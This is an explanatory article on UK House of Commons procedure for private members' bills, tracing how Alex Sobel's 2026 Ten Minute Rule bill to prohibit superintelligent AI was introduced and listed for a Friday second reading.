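# Ten Minute Rule bills in the UK Parliament and the attempt to prohibit superintelligent AI

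## Private members' bills and who controls parliamentary time

A private member's bill is a proposal by an MP or peer who is not a minister to change the general law of the United Kingdom. Ministers introduce almost all the legislation that Parliament passes and control most of the time in the House of Commons, so a bill from anyone else starts at a disadvantage. Ten Minute Rule bills, few of which become law, are private members' bills that begin with a speech of up to ten minutes. In the speech, a backbencher, meaning an MP with no post in the government or on the opposition's front bench, asks the Commons for permission to introduce the bill.

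On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, used this procedure to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The text came from ControlAI, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* as a non-profit organisation that warns of an "extinction risk" from superintelligent systems. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims: to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to move the UK towards leading negotiations on an international agreement. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, though definitions vary. A US Senate bill that Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September covers systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to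 the summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel's bill instead defines superintelligence by a system's capacity to defeat state authorities and damage national security. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed ControlAI's wider campaign, with Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leading the effort. Backing the campaign commits a politician to less than a ban. In his PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel describes the coalition as recognising a security threat and wanting binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

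### From bill to Act

A bill is a draft law before Parliament. It becomes an Act once the House of Commons and the House of Lords have agreed on the same text and the monarch has formally assented to it. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* separates public bills, the great majority, from private bills, which change the law for a single organisation or individual, and hybrid bills, which mix the two. A private member's bill is a public bill, called "private" because the member proposing it is not a minister. If it becomes an Act, it binds everyone in the same way as one that a minister proposed.

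It also has to pass through the same stages as a minister's bill. For a bill that starts in the Commons, UK Parliament's *Bill stages* and UK Parliament's *Stages for PMBs* give this order:

1. First reading: the MP formally presents the bill, and there is no debate on it.
2. Second reading: MPs debate the general principles and decide whether the bill should go on.
3. Committee stage: a committee, usually a small one, examines the text and can amend it.
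4. Report stage: the whole House considers the bill as it left committee and can amend it again.
5. Third reading: MPs accept or reject the finished bill.
6. The other House: the Lords take the bill through the same stages, and any changes they make come back to the Commons for agreement.
7. Royal Assent: the monarch's formal agreement turns the bill into an Act.

Passing a bill takes a long time even when ministers support it. The government's Railways Bill had its first reading on 5 November 2025 and its second on 9 December, according to UK Parliament's list of stages. Its Commons committee stage began on 20 January 2026, its third reading followed on 10 June, and its Lords committee stage began on 8 September, the day of Sobel's speech. The bill was still not law ten months after its first reading, even though it never had to compete for a place on the timetable.

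### Government business comes first

The Commons works under standing orders, which are rules that the House makes for itself. Standing Order No. 14 explains most failures of private members' bills. Its current text, in UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business*, begins, "Save as provided in this order, government business shall have precedence at every sitting." This means the government's bills and motions come before everyone else's unless one of the listed exceptions applies.

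Each exception is a fixed number of days per session (the parliamentary year, whose length varies). Opposition parties have 20 days, and backbenchers have 35 for debates chosen by a committee of MPs, the Backbench Business Committee. Private members' bills have priority on 13 Fridays. The order's definition of backbench business excludes both private members' bills and Ten Minute Rule motions, so the committee cannot give any of its 35 days to a bill that cannot get time on a Friday.

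All private members' bills in the Commons share thirteen Friday sittings a session, each running from 9.30am to 2.30pm. *Private Members' Bills* (2019), by the research charity the Hansard Society, puts the total at about 65 hours. Petitions, urgent questions and government statements can reduce this time.

For 8 September, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Treasury questions, an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and two ministerial statements, followed by Sobel's motion. The Ten Minute Rule allowed one speech of up to ten minutes for the motion and possibly one against. The government's Health Bill was next and was scheduled to complete its remaining Commons stages that day, whereas Sobel's bill could get no further than a first reading.

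A new bill has the best chance of a second reading on the first seven of the 13 Fridays, which the House gives mainly to that stage. From the eighth Friday onwards, Standing Order No. 14 ranks bills by how far they have progressed: those back from the Lords with amendments come first, then third readings, then report and committee stages, and finally second readings, where bills are first debated. The order also affects MPs who have a title but no text. If a bill is not in print by the end of the sitting day before its second reading, it loses the date, and the House will not set another until the text is ready. ControlAI released a full draft on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), so Sobel does not have to write one, but a campaign group's publication does not count as printing by the House.

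Ministers can give a private member's bill extra time on another day, but they seldom do. The Sobel bill is a poor candidate for extra time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of the speech that the government would not support it.

The Commons sets its own standing orders, so it can take time away from ministers if enough MPs vote to do so. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes how MPs did this twice in 2019, giving private members' bills priority on days normally reserved for the government. They passed two Acts intended to prevent the UK from leaving the European Union without a deal, one sponsored in the Commons by Yvette Cooper and the other by Hilary Benn. Those votes needed a majority of the House to defy the government over the year's dominant political question. ControlAI's 125 or so supporters include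 peers, and even if all of them sat in the Commons, they would make up only about a fifth of its 650 members.

### Four ways to introduce a bill

The Commons has three ways to start a private member's bill, and the Lords has a separate system. They differ a good deal in the debating time they offer.

The ballot gives a private member's bill its best chance of getting time on a Friday. At the start of a session, backbench MPs sign a numbered book, without having to say what their bill would be about, and a Deputy Speaker draws 20 of the numbers. MPs with higher places choose their Fridays first. Only the first bill listed for a Friday is certain to be debated. The top seven MPs can each take that place on one of the seven early Fridays, which gives them a large advantage over the other 13. Some winners have no proposal of their own and accept a "handout" bill, drafted by a government department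 and supported by ministers.

The current session opened in May 2026. On 19 May the Speaker told MPs that the draw would take place at 9am on Thursday 21 May (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 19th May 2026*, 2026). Care Not Killing (2026), a group that campaigns against assisted dying, reported that 485 MPs had entered, the most in ten years. Each entrant had about a one in 24 chance of any place and about a one in 69 chance of a place in the top seven. Labour International's *Results of Ballot* (2026) lists Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, in first place. Sobel was not among the 20 MPs drawn.

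Standing Order No. 14 also gives the ballot winners a head start. They present their bills on the fifth Wednesday of the session, which this year was 17 June, and no other backbencher may give notice of a bill until that day has passed. By the time the other routes open, 20 bills are already scheduled for the Fridays.

A Ten Minute Rule bill begins with a motion under Standing Order No. 23, asking the House for leave to introduce the bill. The main attraction is the chance to speak to a full chamber during working hours, soon after questions to ministers. If the House agrees, the MP names a Friday for second reading and the bill joins the list for that day. It has no priority over the ballot bills and will be debated only if the business above it finishes early. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes these bills as often a chance to voice an opinion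 "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed".

Under Standing Order No. 57, an MP introduces a presentation bill by giving notice and then presenting it. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026) explains that Tim Farron, a Liberal Democrat who was due to present a bill on water regulation in the summer, needed neither the House's permission nor a full text, and that there would be no debate or vote. Any backbencher can present a bill this way once the ballot bills have been introduced. A presentation bill has as weak a claim on Friday time as a Ten Minute Rule bill, and the MP does not get to make a speech when introducing it. However, both of the 2019 Brexit Acts started as presentation bills, which suggests that how a bill is introduced matters little once a majority has found time for it.

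Peers have their own ballot, which settles the order in which the first 25 private members' bills are introduced in the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024). A peer must hand in the complete text of a bill before the draw. Afterwards, other peers can introduce bills on any sitting day. The Lords set aside no fixed number of days for private members' bills, so the sponsor negotiates dates with the Government Whips Office, which manages the government's business in that House. Peers do not generally try to block a bill by prolonging debate. But a Lords bill also needs an MP to adopt it in the Commons, where it often arrives late in the session and has to queue for the same Fridays behind bills that started there.

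### What happens when a session ends

A bill that has not received Royal Assent by the end of the parliamentary session normally falls. Its supporters can reintroduce the same text in the next session, which has its own ballot and its own 13 Fridays, but the bill must start again at first reading.

Under Standing Order No. 80A, the Commons can agree to carry a government bill over from one session to the next, but private members' bills cannot be carried over. MPs passed a carry-over motion for the Railways Bill on 9 December 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) records that the bill received its first and second readings again in the new session on 14 May, without a vote. It then continued from the point it had reached in the previous session.

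The rule also applies to bills with far more support than Sobel's. Kim Leadbeater's bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales narrowly passed the Commons but ran out of time in the Lords. The Hansard Society notes that it fell when the 2024–26 session closed, and that discussion moved to whether someone could revive it in the next session.

To get around both the shortage of Fridays and the end of the session, a backbencher can try to amend a government bill, which is debated in government time. Sobel has also done this. He and ControlAI proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, another of the government bills that resumed on 14 May, to give a minister a last-resort power to order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* calls this power a "kill switch". Over the summer, Sobel urged the Lords to take up the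 amendment in the autumn. His proposed ban on superintelligence is not attached to a government bill. It joined the queue behind the ballot bills almost four months into the session, and it will fall unless both Houses pass it before the session ends.

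## Introducing a bill under the Ten Minute Rule

Alex Sobel had no place in the ballot and chose to introduce his bill by a motion under Standing Order No. 23. The earliest version of the order in UK Parliament's records dates from 7 March 1888. Both that version and the current one allow the Speaker to permit a "brief explanatory statement" from the MP making the motion and another from an MP who opposes it. The order sets no time limit, but MPs keep to ten minutes each by convention, according to UK Parliament's *Motion for leave set down for consideration (House of Commons)*. The procedure's everyday name comes from this convention.

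### Getting a slot

Backbenchers can move these motions only on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, with a limit of one per day. MPs introduced between 40 and 75 bills this way in most of the 27 sessions from 1983–84 to 2009–10, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *Private Members’ Bills Procedure* (2010).

To book a slot, an MP must give notice at the Public Bill Office between five and 15 sitting days ahead. This session, MPs could not give notice before Thursday 18 June, the day after the ballot winners presented their bills. The earliest slot was therefore Tuesday 30 June, assuming the House sat from Monday to Thursday as usual. Recess days do not count, so an MP can book a date in early September before leaving for the summer. MPs cannot book Budget day. If the Chancellor schedules the Budget for a day an MP has already booked, the motion moves to the first Monday sitting after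 the Budget.

MPs once had more freedom to book slots, and some used it against the opposing party. In November 1969 Robin Maxwell-Hyslop, the Conservative MP for Tiverton, queued through the night for the Public Bill Office to open. At 10am he handed in notices for his own bill and for those of 70 other MPs, which took every slot until December 1970. Hansard (1969), the official record of debates, includes the row that followed. Niall MacDermot, a Labour MP, said that only one of the 70 had personally asked Maxwell-Hyslop to act for him. Another Labour MP, John Mendelson, said he understood that an opposition whip had been the go-between. (Whips organise their party's MPs and get them to vote.) Maxwell-Hyslop replied that he had asked the office beforehand and it had told him there was no limit.

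The Speaker ruled that Maxwell-Hyslop had kept to the letter of the rules and that only the House could change them. Edward Heath, the Conservative leader, then told Labour MPs that early in the 1951 Parliament a group from their own party, led by Michael Foot, had put down enough Ten Minute Rule bills on one day to crowd out the government's business. The House, he said, had responded with the limit of one a day.

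Neither tactic would work under the current order. The Public Bill Office accepts only one notice a day from each MP, whether for their own bill or a colleague's. MPs cannot book a slot more than 15 sitting days ahead or hold two slots within 15 sitting days.

Whips still help decide who gets a slot. They divide the slots between the parties according to the number of seats each holds, as the Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* (2022) explains. The standing order does not mention this arrangement, but in practice an MP must both get one of their party's slots and give notice at the Public Bill Office. Under this practice, Sobel's slot came out of Labour's share, even though the Labour government did not support his bill.

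### The title comes before the text

An MP can book a slot before announcing the bill's subject. Beyond the Vote's *That leave be given to bring in a Bill* describes a notice from Matt Bishop, the Labour MP for Forest of Dean, that had "details to be provided" where the subject would normally go.

By the time the MP presents the bill, it needs a short title, which is its name, and a long title, which describes what it would do. According to the Hansard Society, neither title can include political slogans or any abbreviations except well-known ones such as "NHS". The bill does not need any clauses at this stage, but any text the MP produces later must stay within the scope of the two titles.

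Two recent bills on related subjects show how much long titles vary in scope. Lord Holmes's bill, introduced in the Lords, has a very broad one, to "make provision for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence; and for connected purposes", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Damian Hinds, a Conservative who won a place in this year's ballot, chose a much narrower one. His long title, on UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), covers a register of the operators of specified automated software and the duties of those operators, including how their software accesses material that others have published online.

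A broad title suits an MP who has not settled the details or expects to negotiate them, because the clauses can change considerably and still fall within it. But it also gives other MPs more room to propose amendments. A narrow title lets the sponsor tell colleagues exactly what they are being asked to support and keep out unrelated proposals, though the sponsor may be unable to add something later if the title does not cover it.

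The long title of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, specifies a ban on developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence systems. It then adds the broader phrase "to establish monitoring and control powers", without specifying who would hold the powers or what they would monitor. This wording leaves plenty of room for the draft's provisions on precursors, the resources and AI skills that bring superintelligence closer.

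The long title does not mention international negotiations, although ControlAI lists them among its three aims. Any clause on them would have to come under "and for connected purposes", which the Hansard Society says is permissible where a bill covers a number of minor matters. An obligation to seek a worldwide ban is not a minor matter. Figueiredo reported that the bill was meant as a first step towards international rules, so the campaign's main goal depends on this phrase, the vaguest in the title.

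### The speech and the vote

Ten Minute Rule motions come after questions to ministers, urgent questions and government statements, and before the main debate of the day. In April, the Speaker told MPs that a debate on a possible referral to the Committee of Privileges, which investigates alleged breaches of the House's rights, would come after "any urgent questions and statements and any ten-minute rule Bill" (Hansard, 2026). A backbencher with a slot therefore speaks before business that may matter far more to party leaders.

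The motion comes up no earlier than 12.30pm on a Tuesday or Wednesday, according to the timetable in w4mp (2017), a guide for people who work for MPs. An urgent question or a statement delays it. The House of Commons Information Office notes that the chamber and press gallery are both likely to be well filled then.

Nobody may interrupt the sponsor's speech or the opponent's. There is no wider debate, no minister has to reply, and the sponsor cannot speak again to answer the opponent. The exchange takes up to 20 minutes, or longer if there is a vote.

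The Speaker then asks whether the bill's sponsor should have leave to bring it in. An MP who spoke against the bill may be content to have put an objection on record and not force a vote. But if an MP calls out "No", the House divides, and MPs vote by walking through one of two lobbies. The sponsor must supply two tellers for the Aye lobby, who are MPs that count the votes. If the sponsor loses the vote, they cannot introduce the bill.

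The Commons rarely refuses leave to introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill. Between 1983–84 and 2009–10 it refused leave 93 times, while MPs introduced 1,328 such bills, according to House of Commons Information Office figures. This is a refusal rate of about 6.5 per cent. The rate fell from about 11 per cent in the first ten sessions (58 of 549 motions) to 2.5 per cent in the last ten (12 of 479). The figures stop in 2010, so they don't show the current rate.

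Such a low rate makes a successful motion weak evidence of support. The House has agreed that the MP may introduce a bill but has not approved the policy. An MP who thinks the proposal is bad can let it through in September and still oppose it at second reading. Opponents have little reason to spend time on a division on a Tuesday afternoon when a single objection on a Friday may hold up the bill.

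An MP who loses the vote on leave may have to wait until the next session to bring the proposal back. The Hansard Society points out that an MP cannot use a private member's bill to duplicate a decision that the House has already made in the same session.

### Presentation and printing

If the House grants leave, the MP presents the bill straight away. The Public Bill Office supplies a "dummy bill", a paper that stands in for the text. The MP carries it to the bar of the House, the line at the far end of the chamber from the Speaker, bows, walks five paces, bows again, and bows a third time before reaching the mace. The MP then hands the dummy bill to the Clerk at the Table, who reads out the short title, which completes the bill's first reading. The Speaker asks, "Second reading what day?", and the MP names a Friday.

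Other MPs can also put their names to the bill. On a ballot or presentation bill, the sponsor can list up to 11 supporters, none of them ministers. A Ten Minute Rule motion carries only the name of the MP who moves it. Once the House has given leave, the Speaker asks who will prepare and bring in the bill, and the MP reads out a list of supporters.

Many Ten Minute Rule bills never get further than this. An MP who mainly wanted to make the speech does not need to write any clauses, and the House of Commons Information Office observes that the publicity is often enough. UK Parliament's pages for three bills from the 2024–26 session, the *Housing Estates Bill*, the *Freight Crime Bill* and the *Assets of Community Value (Sports Facilities) Bill*, list no papers. Each bill had a name, a sponsor and an entry in the official list of legislation, but no published text to debate.

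A bill in that condition cannot have a second reading. An MP who is serious about changing the law has the time between the speech and the chosen Friday to finish drafting it.

### Ten Minute Rule or presentation

Sobel could have used the presentation route instead, and the bill would have had no worse a claim on Friday time. An MP who presents a bill doesn't need to secure one of the two weekly Ten Minute Rule slots or risk the House refusing its introduction. The route works well for small changes that nobody objects to. The House of Commons Information Office gives the example of the Protection of Birds (Amendment) Bill, which went through all its Commons stages in 67 seconds in July 1976. MPs also use presentation to keep an issue alive after making a Ten Minute Rule speech on it in an earlier session.

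The reasons for using the Ten Minute Rule are almost all about attention. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule bill?* gives two, which are to build momentum that may lead the government to act later and to raise the MP's profile among colleagues and constituents. The House of Commons Information Office adds a third, testing opinion in the House on a subject that an MP may want to legislate on in a future session. The test is rough because MPs seldom force a vote, but the sponsor can at least learn from an opposing speech where the resistance lies.

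The Ten Minute Rule was a fairly easy choice for a ban on superintelligence. The bill was too contentious to pass unnoticed, as the 1976 bird protection bill had, and ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, wanted publicity. A presentation bill would have given the group a bill title to cite but no speech to report.

Sponsors also choose supporters partly for publicity. The Hansard Society notes that the list can show interest across the parties and draw attention to prominent members who back the bill. A long list of members from the sponsor's own party is less useful. Sobel sits on the government side, so the most useful supporters for him would be Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who could show that the concern extends beyond Labour's back benches.

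Second readings have priority on the first seven Fridays, but ballot bills will usually have taken the best places on those days. Choosing a later Friday gives the sponsor more time to prepare the text and talk to ministers, but puts the bill lower in the queue. A sensible sponsor checks what is already listed, since time may be left over if the first bill is short and uncontroversial. An MP can also name a Friday on which the House is not due to sit, but this is useful only if the House later decides to sit that day.

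### The motion on 8 September

Sobel's motion appeared on UK Parliament's agenda under the heading "Artificial superintelligence". The sitting opened at 11.30am, and the earliest he could have moved the motion was 12.30pm, but he had to wait well beyond that because an urgent question and two statements came first. Luckily for him, the second statement was on online safety, so MPs interested in technology already had a reason to be in the chamber.

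An event about the bill had taken place in Westminster the day before. The small audience included some MPs, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, told them there was a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as the coordinated sabotage of financial systems or power grids.

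Sobel had set out his own case in PoliticsHome before the speech. He wanted ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and argued that the danger of losing control of AI would grow the longer countries delayed international talks. He called for the UK to include AI safety and regulation in its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, and described the present moment as "an early warning shot". His case is for diplomacy at least as much as for a change in domestic law, yet the draft's long title does not mention negotiations.

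According to Mynet, Sobel told the Commons that his was the first bill in any G7 parliament to aim at prohibiting superintelligence. That claim stands if Senator Bernie Sanders had not yet formally introduced his own bill in Washington, but reports differ on whether he had. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, five days before Sobel's. Mynet reported that Sanders had only announced his plan, and that his office expected him to introduce the bill in the coming weeks. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti also wrote that Sanders had "announced" legislation, and he called Sobel's bill the first of its kind in the world. Miotti founded ControlAI, which drafted the British bill and advised on the American one, so he was well placed to know the timetable but also had an interest in which bill came first.

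The House gave Sobel leave to introduce the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the bill has been introduced and has a second reading date of 13 November 2026. An MP can name a date only after the House has agreed to the motion, so MPs must have either let it through without a vote or approved it in a vote. Neither result would show that a majority of the Commons wants a ban.

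Miotti wrote that Sobel introduced the bill "with cross-party support". This is the campaign's own description, and it leaves out how many MPs from each party put their names to the bill. The press reported larger figures, but for other kinds of support. A week after the speech, Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Some of them sit in the Lords, so they could not have been among its supporters in the Commons. Their request is still better evidence of support for the bill than the 125 or so names behind ControlAI's wider campaign, because it was about this proposal, though it came from little more than half as many people.

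The slot succeeded in getting attention for the bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the British and American proposals together in TIME on the day of the speech, and specialist and legal publications followed. Mondaq's article called the bill "arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK to date". Its subject may justify that description, but the Freight Crime Bill had passed the same procedural test.

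How Sobel handles the text will give a better idea of his intentions. ControlAI's draft appears to be the only full version made public so far, but he does not have to use it unchanged. He can shorten or soften it to try to win over ministers, provided it stays within the titles he gave the House. The date he chose left him more than nine weeks, and if the Commons sits on Thursday 12 November, he has until the end of that day to have a bill in print.

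## Getting a second reading on a Friday

A bill must be printed before MPs can debate it, and even then a debate is not guaranteed. Most Ten Minute Rule bills stop at second reading, usually without a vote. According to the Institute for Government, only one private member's bill, on hunting trophies, went to a division at second reading in the 2019–24 parliament. Opponents seldom need to outvote a bill, because they can more easily use the Friday timetable to stop it.

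MPs do sometimes defeat a bill outright. On Friday 11 September 2026, three days after Sobel's speech, they voted against a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek medical help to end their lives (PoliticsHome, *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill*, 2026). Assisted dying is one of the few subjects that can fill the chamber on a Friday. For most bills, most MPs are away in their constituencies, and the few left at Westminster decide what happens.

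### The order of the day's bills

Even on the first seven of the 13 Fridays, a Ten Minute Rule bill may have several ballot bills ahead of it. The Hansard Society explains that MPs who came eighth or lower in the ballot usually have to accept second or third place on the agenda for one of those days.

A sponsor who has not secured a second reading by the end of the seventh Friday can try on the remaining six, but second readings then come last, after even the report and committee stages that MPs began on an earlier Friday and did not finish. Lords amendments take up most of the thirteenth Friday, which is known as the "slaughter of the innocents" because so many bills fail on it.

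A Friday sitting runs from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and no rule divides those five hours between the bills. For a government bill, MPs normally agree a programme motion, a timetable that fixes when debate must end. Private members' bills have no programme motion, so the first bill can take up the whole day.

Low attendance can stop even the first bill. If fewer than 40 MPs take part in a vote, counting the Speaker and the tellers, the House has to postpone the bill it is debating to another Friday. An opponent can exploit this by waiting until the chamber empties and then moving "that the House do sit in private", solely to force a vote that too few MPs attend. Supporters can protect their bill by moving the same motion at 9.30am, while enough of them are present, so that nobody can use it later in the day. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) records a motion to sit in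 private on Friday 4 September, followed by a decision on the second reading of the Infants, Parents and Carers Bill.

### Talking a bill out

If MPs are still debating a bill at 2.30pm, the debate stops and the sponsor has to name another Friday. One or two determined MPs can therefore block a bill by making the debate last until then, a tactic known as talking it out. The Speaker could limit the length of speeches under Standing Order No. 47, but by custom does not for private members' bills.

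If the bill's supporters interrupt an opponent to correct a mistake, they use up time that the opponent would otherwise have to fill. They are therefore better off saying little, which leaves opponents to make most of the speeches even though most of those present may support the bill.

Votes also use up time. If enough MPs shout on both sides when the Speaker puts a question, the House must hold a division, which can last 15 to 20 minutes even when only a few dozen MPs take part. Some opponents dawdle in the voting lobby, and the Hansard Society says the Speaker quite often has to send the Serjeant at Arms, the official responsible for order in the House, to find out what is causing the delay.

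MPs who want to stop the second bill on the list can also prolong the debate on the first, without criticising the second bill or even mentioning it. That makes it hard for the second bill's sponsor to prove that anyone blocked it, since an MP who speaks at length on the first bill may be genuinely interested in the subject.

Supporters can try to end the debate and bring on the vote by moving the closure, a motion "that the Question be now put". The Speaker has to accept the motion first, and will refuse it at second reading if the debate has been too short. The Speaker usually accepts a closure in the last hour of the sitting. But if MPs do not reach a bill until 2pm, they can debate it for only half an hour before the sitting ends, and the Speaker may well decide that this is not enough.

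If the Speaker accepts the closure, at least 100 MPs must vote for it to pass. This is about 15 per cent of the House, which is easy to reach on a Wednesday but hard on a Friday. If the closure succeeds, MPs immediately vote on the second reading. If it fails, the debate resumes and uses up more of the remaining time.

An example shows how much the 100-vote rule matters. Suppose five bills are waiting for a second reading on the same Friday. A motion to sit in private takes the first 15 minutes. MPs then debate the first bill for an hour and a half, until 11.15am, and agree to its second reading without a vote.

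Two MPs are determined to stop the second bill. By 2pm the House has been debating it for two and three-quarter hours, one of them is still speaking, and a supporter moves the closure. The Speaker accepts it. Ninety MPs vote in favour and none against, with the two opponents acting as tellers for the Noes, but the closure fails because it needs 100 votes in favour. The division has taken 15 minutes, so the opponent has to speak for only another 15 minutes before the sitting ends and the bill runs out of time.

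Those 90 MPs could easily have passed the second reading, which needs only a simple majority and a quorum of 40. A closure needs at least 100 votes in favour, however few MPs oppose it. A vote of 101 to 100 would have ended the debate, even though the House was almost evenly split.

The House has not debated the other three bills. After 2.30pm they can go forward only if nobody objects. An MP objects to the third and fourth, but nobody objects to the fifth, so it gets its second reading in a few seconds. The second bill did not get a second reading, even though it had 90 supporters in the building.

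Sobel would struggle to win a closure even if the House reached his bill. About 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to back it, but peers can't vote in the Commons. If all of them could, and stayed in London on a Friday to do so, he would still need up to 30 more votes to reach the 100 that a closure requires.

### How a single objection works

At 2.30pm the Clerk reads out the titles of the bills that the House has not reached. If the sponsor still wants to go ahead, the Speaker puts the question on second reading. The bill gets its second reading if nobody objects, but a single MP can stop it by calling "Object". The Speaker then asks the sponsor to name another day.

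The objector does not have to give a reason, and the official report need not identify them. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) reproduces the Hansard record of one such afternoon, when "Hon. Members" objected to bill after bill. The Animal Shelters (Licensing) Bill moved to the following Friday and the Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill to September. Westminster Brief lists more of the bills, including one on bailiffs that moved to March 2026 and one on charges for NHS care that moved to April.

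A week later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025), MPs again objected to second readings, this time for bills on hospice funding and the Bank of England's inflation targets. They also objected to the Controlled Drugs (Procedure for Specification) Bill, which had already been through committee without amendment. MPs can therefore still object to a bill at report stage, after it has passed its second reading.

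Many of these objections come from the government. A government whip can call "Object" to any bill that ministers do not want, and the Institute for Government's account suggests that whips once did this to nearly every bill the House had not debated. This lets ministers stop a bill without making a speech against it or asking their own MPs to vote it down, and constituents who supported the bill may never learn who was responsible.

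Whips now object less routinely, and more bills get a second reading without debate, although this is still rare. The Institute for Government attributes the change partly to controversy over objections. In the best-known case, in June 2018, the Conservative MP Sir Christopher Chope stopped a bill to criminalise upskirting (taking photographs under someone's clothing without their consent). The Hansard Society says he talked the bill out, but the Institute for Government says he objected to it. In February 2019 he also blocked a bill on female genital mutilation. The government took over both measures to get them into law quickly.

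Those bills recovered because ministers wanted them to pass. A sponsor has fewer options when a government whip objects. The sponsor can keep naming new Fridays until the session ends, but each time the bill is listed behind those already scheduled for that day. Choosing a distant date leaves time to negotiate. A department that dislikes most of a bill may accept one part of it, and a sponsor who agrees to drop the rest can ask the whips not to object next time.

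If ministers will not change their position, the sponsor can use the objection to generate publicity or bring the bill back in the next session. Three bills listed for second reading on 13 November 2026, on car parks, bailiffs and inflation targets, had the same titles as bills that met objections in July 2025.

### The Sobel bill on 13 November 2026

In late October, the UK Parliament's calendar listed 28 bills for second reading on Friday 13 November. Sobel's was twelfth, under the title "Artificial Superintelligence Bill". The title of ControlAI's draft also includes the word "Security".

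The Homes and Planning Bill, sponsored by Andrew George, the Liberal Democrat MP for St Ives, was first on the list. UK Parliament's *Homes and Planning Bill* (2026) classes it as a ballot bill. Three more Liberal Democrat bills and a Labour one came next, followed by five from Chope, the MP for Christchurch. He is the MP best known for blocking other people's bills, and he had 13 of the day's 28, more than any other MP.

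Sobel's bill would have had half an hour only if the 11 bills above it had taken no more than four and a half hours in total, or less than 25 minutes each on average. One reasonably full debate on housing would have used up most of that time. His only realistic chance was to get the bill through after 2.30pm without an objection. But the government had already ruled out supporting it, as Figueiredo reported in September, so a whip had good reason to object. Mondaq also said the bill was unlikely to get much further without ministers' support.

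George's bill would have required planning permission to turn a home into a second or holiday home. ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reported that it also stalled on the Friday and that George blamed ministers for blocking it. He said they had called the bill unnecessary and its proposals unworkable. He disputed this because Labour had introduced the same planning policy in Wales. He offered to work with ministers in committee on the part about community rights and to bring the proposal back in another form.

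ABC Money does not explain how ministers blocked the bill, and its account of the procedure should be read with some caution. It says George introduced the bill on 3 November, but UK Parliament's page already listed it in June. In mid-November, the latest votes listed on *What did Parliament vote on this week?*, a page on the Commons vote-tracking website Ayes and Noes, were from 11 November. If the list was complete, there was no division on a closure or on the second reading on Friday 13 November, which would fit a bill that opponents talked out. This is weak evidence, because the site may not have added Friday's votes yet.

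The outcome for Sobel's bill is unconfirmed, and so is any new date for its second reading. ABC Money does not mention it. If George's bill was still under debate at 2.30pm, the House debated nothing else on the list, and Sobel's bill could have advanced only if no MP in the chamber objected. If it went no further, an MP most likely objected. Sobel may instead have postponed it or missed Thursday's deadline for having the text printed.

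Ayes and Noes gives Friday 27 November as the next day of Commons business. This was probably another date for private members' bills, since the House seldom sits on a Friday for anything else. Sobel could have asked for that date if he needed one, but with only two weeks to go, his bill would have been placed behind those already listed.

George's experience is discouraging for Sobel, whatever happened to the superintelligence bill that afternoon. George had a ballot place and the top position on the list, and he said his supporters included Labour and Green MPs as well as Liberal Democrats, but he still could not get his bill past ministers who opposed it.

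### Whether the rules should change

The Hansard Society and the Commons Procedure Committee, a group of MPs that reviews how the House works, are among the critics who argue that the Friday rules mislead the public. Someone who reads that an MP's bill to ban superintelligence has its second reading on 13 November will reasonably expect a debate that day. A debate was always unlikely because the bill was twelfth on the list.

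They also object to the power the rules give to a few MPs. The Hansard Society argues that the procedure works against proper debate, because supporters who speak help to use up the time. A bill can have a clear majority among the MPs present and still fail because the House never votes on it. Voters then have no division list showing where their MP stood.

The argument for keeping the rules is that bills which receive so little scrutiny should at least have wide consent. A bill that meets no objection after 2.30pm passes its second reading without debate, and the committee that examines it next cannot usually call witnesses. The right to object lets any MP insist on a debate, and the 100-vote closure prevents a few dozen supporters from pushing a bill through while other MPs are away.

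The need for scrutiny is a better defence of objecting to a bill than of talking it out. It would be odd for the Commons to approve a ban on an entire line of technology in a few seconds on a Friday afternoon, and people who want such a ban should want MPs to discuss it first. Talking a bill out wastes time that MPs could have spent examining it. But even objecting does little for scrutiny in practice, since most bills that meet an objection never get a debate.

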